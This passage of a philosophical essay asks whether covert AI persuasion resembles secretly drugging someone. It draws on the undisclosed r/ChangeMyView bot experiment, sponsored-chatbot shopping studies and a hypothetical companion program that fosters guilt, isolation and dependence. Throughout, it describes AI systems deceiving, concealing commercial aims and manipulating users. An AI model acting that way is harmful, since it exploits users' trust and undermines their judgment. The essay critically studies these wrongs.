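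Some of the accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a man who had survived rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that they could tailor the comment. The researchers also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. They said they had checked every comment before posting it.

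People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posters to human or AI replies, and many human commenters may have put in less effort. A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed, which could mean a small concession or a complete reversal.

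The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Many users were angry, and the moderators complained to the university, arguing that people don't come to the forum to be experimented on. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make legal demands. The researchers replied that the subject was important and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible.

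Before the study, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risk to users was small. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

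The researchers never made their names public, and only a short summary of their results is available. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the bots' tactics, still lists the summary as anonymous. So the best-known figures on covert persuasion outside a laboratory come from a paper that never went through the usual checks.

The posters had asked people to change their minds, which makes the influence itself less objectionable than Daniel's drug. But permission for one thing isn't permission for another, as Parmer says of a guest who smashes the furniture. Someone who invites arguments from other people hasn't agreed to hear from an invented rape survivor, or to have a program guess their ethnicity in order to persuade them.

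### Lasting effects and vulnerable people

Apart from the follow-ups to single conversations, none of these experiments lasted longer than a few months. We don't know what years of slight steering by the same chatbot would do. The effects might add up, or people might learn to ignore the steering. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of a single conversation fade rapidly, which is encouraging, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could influence her again before the last effect has worn off.

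The participants were also mostly adults who had signed up for paid online research. Experimenters can't ethically expose people to serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used made-up funds and supplements, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. So there is little experimental evidence about the people for whom covert influence might be most dangerous, such as children, people with psychosis, or lonely people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. Averages can also hide strong effects on such people, because an average shift of 1 point in 100 could come from a small shift in many people or a drastic one in very few.

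Other writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them, we would already see political campaigns and intelligence agencies using it successfully, and we don't. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of sudden political upheaval, but it is less convincing about covert influence, which is hard to see when it works. For example, the bots on r/ChangeMyView argued with people for months before the moderators told users about them.

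Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that few people outside a paid experiment will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a persuasive chatbot. How much contact people have with a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. By that reasoning, a popular assistant that people already consult on many subjects would be a greater concern than a more persuasive campaign bot that few people use.

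### Bypassed or misinformed?

These experiments measure whether people changed their minds, but rarely how it happened. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuading people with reasons from manipulating them. A chatbot that makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes is hard to classify, because people can see every claim but hardly anyone could check them all in that time.

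If someone changes her mind because she believes a false statistic, she has been misinformed, but she has still weighed a reason, so her deliberation hasn't been bypassed. She might instead be impressed by the number of claims, regardless of their content, and then the change would depend much less on her reasons. Or she might have no time to think of objections before the next reply arrives. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data don't settle why the number of claims matters.

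A better test would keep the number of claims fixed and vary their quality in ways that participants can judge for themselves. For example, half the participants could read 20 true facts that support a policy, and the other half 20 true facts that have little to do with it. If both groups changed their views equally, the process would be insensitive to reasons in Douglas's sense. If only the relevant facts changed people's views, the AI would be influencing them through their deliberation, even when some of its claims were false.

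## Where does the comparison between AI persuasion and a drug fail?

Suppose that Daniel leaves the tea alone. Ruth has been asking an AI assistant what to do about the house, and he secretly pays the company that runs it to have the assistant steer her towards selling. It is tempting to say that he might as well have drugged her. As an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Secretly drugging someone into a choice violates a right of theirs.
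2. Covert persuasion by AI is like secretly drugging someone in the relevant respect.
3. So covert persuasion by AI violates the same right.

Few people would reject the first premise when the drug serves only the interests of the person giving it. To judge the second, we need to know why drugging someone is wrong, because that determines which respect is relevant.

If giving Ruth the drug is wrong only because it puts something into her body, the second premise is false. Followers of Kant would probably reject the premise too, since they think telling people things leaves them free to decide what to believe. On Douglas's test, the premise is true of AI influences that work regardless of the reasons for the change. Douglas claims only that "some of the more familiar forms" of online influence wrong us. Ratoff's test covers more, because he objects to any influence that doesn't openly engage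 a person's reason.

Secrecy can't be the main reason why drugging someone violates a right over the mind, because a barista who openly sprays her customer with an antidepressant still wrongs him. Covert AI persuasion is hidden by definition, but that doesn't show it violates the same right as the drug.

Definitions of manipulation can also make the second premise look easier to establish than it is. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how language models manipulate people over several turns of conversation, defines manipulation as covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" rational deliberation. But the strategies it covers include concealing facts and invoking false authority, which don't bypass deliberation the way the flashed word did.

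### Words and chemistry

The drug would raise Ruth's trust even if she spoke no English, whereas the assistant can't change her mind unless she understands what it writes. Both change her brain, as everything she learns does, but they differ in kind because only the assistant works through her understanding. The difference isn't decisive, since an unwilling subject can reasonably object to a hypnotist who uses only words. Understanding matters mainly because someone who has understood a claim can usually doubt it.

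Another difference in kind is that a drug intrudes on the body. The objection to the barista almost disappeared when a barely audible song replaced her drug. So our confidence that Daniel's drug violates a right probably comes partly from what it does to Ruth's body, and that reason doesn't apply to a conversation.

### What has to respond to reasons?

AI influences vary in how far they respond to reasons, and it can be hard to tell which ones do. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot promoted them regardless of merit. When it actively promoted them, 61.2 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8 percent when it only showed them first.

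This doesn't prove that the influence was insensitive to reasons. A barrister also argues for whichever client she gets, and nobody thinks she interferes with the jurors' minds. If Douglas's test took into account how the speaker came to hold a position, most professional advocacy would fail it. It makes more sense to ask whether the listener's own change of mind was a response to reasons.

In the transcripts, the best predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book was how much more often the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to the other books. The next best was how flatly it described the other books. A true warning that a thriller drags in the middle is a reason to skip it, while a flat description isn't much of a reason, although people may sensibly prefer a book they know more about. These are only correlations, because the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation.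 They are consistent with readers weighing what the chatbot told them, even though it had selected that information unfairly.

If that is what happened, the process differed in kind from a drug's. But an AI system that strengthened a habit through random rewards, as loot boxes may do, would be like a drug in this respect.

### Could Ruth stop it or find out?

Ruth can resist the assistant without suspecting anything, if she finds its arguments weak, but she has no such defence against a tasteless drug in her tea. She might also protect herself from the assistant by accident. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The finding covers what the models recommended, not what people bought, and a user has to think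 of making the request. Still, Ruth could do nothing comparable to neutralise the tea, so the drug and the assistant differ in degree, sometimes by a lot.

Ruth can close the chat whenever she likes, but as long as she thinks she is getting advice, she has no more reason to do so than to pour away her tea. Lachman (2026) points out that we can walk away from a used-car salesman because we know he is after a profit, whereas a chatbot's pitch may be invisible and sound like a trusted friend. Labelling the influence may also be difficult. According to *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), the usual rules on disclosing sponsorship are written for visible advertisements, but a sponsor can influence how the assistant words its own answers. In the shopping experiment, only 22.3 percent of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6 percent did when it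 was told to hide its aim.

Ruth can, however, check what the assistant tells her, for example by asking a second builder about the roof. Omissions are harder to check for, because she would have to guess what was missing. But if she has drunk the tea, she has to check using the judgment that the drug has distorted. This difference in degree seems to me to matter more than how easily she can leave.

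Ruth's drug always works by stipulation, while real persuasion often fails, but this difference matters less than one might expect. Douglas thought you would wrong Lucien just as much with an unreliable device that happened to work. If the chatbot's promotion put nobody off the sponsored books, about 34 in every 100 shoppers chose one because of it. The promotion's failure to move the others doesn't weaken any complaint those shoppers have.

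The drug is in one way easier to reverse, because it wears off within an hour, while a false belief about the roof may last until someone corrects it. But a belief can respond to a correction. After the shopping experiment, the researchers told participants which books the chatbot had promoted and let them choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. About a third had kept the book the first time. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. It may have, but a drug that made people like a book could produce the same result, so this doesn't distinguish persuasion from drugging.

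### Who takes Daniel's place?

An AI system can take the place of either the drug, which has no intentions, or Daniel, who does. If a sponsor tells an assistant what to promote, the assistant is in the drug's place and the sponsor intends the result, as Daniel does. The case is different in kind if a system has learned in training that flattery keeps people talking, and nobody planned or noticed this.

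Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that technology can leave people manipulated even if only an agent with intentions can manipulate. He separates what a manipulator does from what happens to the target. In the film *Ex Machina*, an android, Ava, feigns love for an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks that Caleb has been manipulated whether or not Ava has intentions, and that Othello's mental states would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

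Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. It isn't enough for the injustice to be one of the causes. In an example he borrows from David Enoch, a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with nothing to do but play the piano, and she develops a passion for it. Nobody would call her passion manipulated, because she could have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

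This explains why Caleb's complaint doesn't seem to depend on a theory of machine minds. But the account seems too broad. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger does so because of an injustice, but the mugger has coerced him, not manipulated him. Klenk also says that a city manipulates its citizens if its underpasses are so low that some of them can't get to the public beach, though "excludes" seems more accurate. The account also can't support the comparison with a drug, because we would need to show that the AI had done Ruth an injustice before we could call her manipulated.

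The comparison does not depend on calling the chatbot's influence "manipulation", however, because someone can infringe a right by accident. Thomson's man who burned his neighbour by flipping a light switch infringed a right without meaning to. If a factory accidentally leaked Daniel's drug into the water supply, the drug would alter people's minds without their consent, though nobody was trying to influence them. A chatbot could infringe a right over the mind in the same way. Intention matters more to blame than to whether a right was infringed. A company that discovers what its system has learned and leaves it running is more to blame than the man with the light switch. Klenk accepts that sometimes nobody may be to blame for what has already happened, but he thinks we should concentrate on who is responsible for preventing such influence.

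### Ways in which a drug understates the problem

Unlike the drug in the tea, a chatbot can use what Ruth has told it about her debts or her mother. Akbulut and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether such tailoring makes AI more persuasive, though personalised descriptions did predict the choice of a sponsored book in the shopping experiment. Even if tailoring didn't make the chatbot more persuasive, Ruth could still object to the company using her confidences against her.

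Daniel also has to drug Ruth again each time he wants something, whereas people return to a chatbot of their own accord. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman who has long confided in a chatbot as she would in an old friend. He notes that users sometimes grieve when an update changes such a system, and worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes how effects that look limited in one exchange can build up. If they do, AI persuasion is more like a slowly developing addiction than an hour of misplaced trust.

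AI persuasion can also reach far more people than Daniel could drug. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The mistakes of a million separate advisers partly cancel out, but a single system advising a million people can bias them all in the same direction. This increases the damage that one decision by a company can do, though it doesn't make the wrong to Ruth any worse.

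### Wronging someone with good reasons

If the assistant changes Ruth's mind by giving her reasons, a right like Douglas's probably doesn't protect her, but she may still have a complaint. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that people can wrong each other even when they use only rational persuasion. In their cases, a persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving her genuine reasons, she changes it because she recognises those reasons, and the persuader intends all this. These conditions rule out lies and threats but not hidden aims. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion more narrowly, requiring its goals to be transparent.

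In one case, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the regulars he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open. Charles reasons well and reaches the false conclusion she intended.

In another case, from Claudia Mills, a politician talks about jobs in a struggling, conservative neighbourhood and leaves out his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian audience about that support, but not about his plan to cut funding for AIDS research. Mills found this acceptable because nobody can cover everything in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he leaves out whatever would lose him votes, even if his listeners care about it a great deal. In separate work on targeting, Mitchell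 argues that a campaign can mislead people just by choosing who sees which arguments. A chatbot could take this further because it speaks to each voter alone, with no reporter present to compare what it tells them.

Mitchell and Douglas also discuss people who try to persuade someone about a matter that is none of their business. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and hasn't asked anyone for advice. Alice, who is only an acquaintance, presses her with good reasons for choosing one of her options. The same thing can happen online if an algorithm infers that Bertha is pregnant and shows her videos by a celebrity she feels she knows. This case is less convincing, since Bertha can hear a good argument too early and still make up her own mind. The case applies better to a chatbot that raises a private matter unprompted than to one that answers a question.

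Daphne's case is the clearest because she deceives Charles. So it shows that influence can work entirely through someone's reasoning and still wrong them, but not that the wrong is anything like drugging.

### Three assistants

Suppose that Ruth consults three different assistants. The first tells her at the start that it will argue for selling, and then does so.

The second secretly works for an estate agency that will earn a commission if she sells. It tells her only true things, about the roof, the heating bills and the pleasant flats in town. It doesn't mention the commission, or the new railway station that will soon make the house much more valuable.

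The third is a companion program that she began talking to after her mother died. Over several months it has encouraged her to rely on it and to see less of her friends. It makes her feel guilty whenever she tries to log off, and it now suggests she sell the house to pay for a more expensive subscription.

| Feature | Drug in the tea | Open arguer | Sponsor's assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
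| Route | Chemical | Understood words | Understood words | Understood words |
| Responds to her reasons | No | Yes | Yes, among those it gives her | Only partly |
| She can resist it | No | Yes | Yes, if its case is weak | With difficulty |
| Reliable | Yes, by stipulation | No | No | Perhaps more so over time |
| She can leave or check | Not once she has drunk it | Yes | She can check claims, but hardly omissions | She can leave, but it hurts |
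| Enters her body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wears off or can be undone | Within an hour | If she hears better arguments | If she learns what it left out | Slowly |
| Who intends the result | Daniel | Whoever set it up | The agency | The company, or nobody |

The open arguer differs from the drug in almost every row. It could still wrong Ruth, for instance by making things up or by giving her more claims than she could check, but we can explain those wrongs without comparing it to the drug.

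The sponsor's assistant probably passes Douglas's test, because Ruth changes her mind in response to real reasons. It may even pass Ratoff's, since she can see the reasons and only the motive is hidden. So it doesn't seem to violate the right that the drug violates. Yet most people would say it wrongs her, and her position is much like Charles's outside the closed shop.

The companion is the most like a drug. Lachman cites research in which chatbots appealed to guilt and the fear of missing out, and the companion's appeals to guilt work on Ruth whether or not she has anything to feel guilty about. Her attachment may respond to reasons in the first few weeks, since a lonely woman has a good reason to want company, but that doesn't explain why it should keep growing as she loses her friends. The companion is more like an addictive drug that Daniel could threaten to withhold than like the drug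 in the tea. Secrecy also plays a smaller part, because Ruth has always known that she was talking to a program.

### Deception, breach of trust and domination

The sponsor's assistant deceives Ruth, so we can explain what is wrong with it without appealing to a right over the mind. It lets her falsely believe that it is advising her for her own sake and that she has heard the main considerations. If the wrong is deception, telling her about the commission and the railway station should remove most of it. By contrast, being open about the spray did little to excuse the barista. Deception explains less of what is wrong with the companion, which could do most of its damage without giving Ruth any false beliefs.

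Breach of trust covers more of the companion's conduct. A billboard that mentioned only the advantages of living in a flat would wrong nobody, because people don't rely on billboards for advice. But Ruth's solicitor would wrong her by secretly taking a commission from the buyer, even if the price was fair and everything the solicitor said was true. English law can require an agent to hand over a secret commission to the client even if the client lost nothing. The companion similarly encourages Ruth to rely on it and then uses that reliance against her.

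It is less clear whether a program can betray anyone. Klenk observes that people can respond to these systems as they would to a person without believing that one is there, and that this may lead them to rely on the systems without a proper basis. But a company that sells a product as a trustworthy adviser invites people to rely on it, so the company can owe them a duty even if the program can't. The bots on r/ChangeMyView had no relationship with their targets, so breach of trust explains little about that case, and deception explains it better.

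Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold that someone who can interfere in your life whenever he likes dominates you even if he never does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. This explains why we might worry about Ruth even if nobody has steered her yet. The company behind her assistant may have behaved perfectly so far, but it could change the assistant tomorrow without her noticing. Robert Sparrow raised a similar worry about moral enhancement. The company has less power over Ruth if she can easily switch to a competitor, or if outsiders can inspect what it does. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests independent audits of the instructions that companies give their chatbots, which would help with domination. It also suggests separating recommendations from commercial aims, which would do more to prevent breaches of trust.

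Domination is a poor explanation of why a single trick is wrong. If a stranger used Daphne's method to persuade Ruth to give up her house and then disappeared, he would have cheated her without ever having lasting power over her.

Loot boxes may fit none of these three models. The makers of a free game can use them without lying to players, nobody relies on the game for advice, and the makers may have no other hold over the players. If the makers wrong the players, the best explanation may still be the one Douglas gives for drugs.
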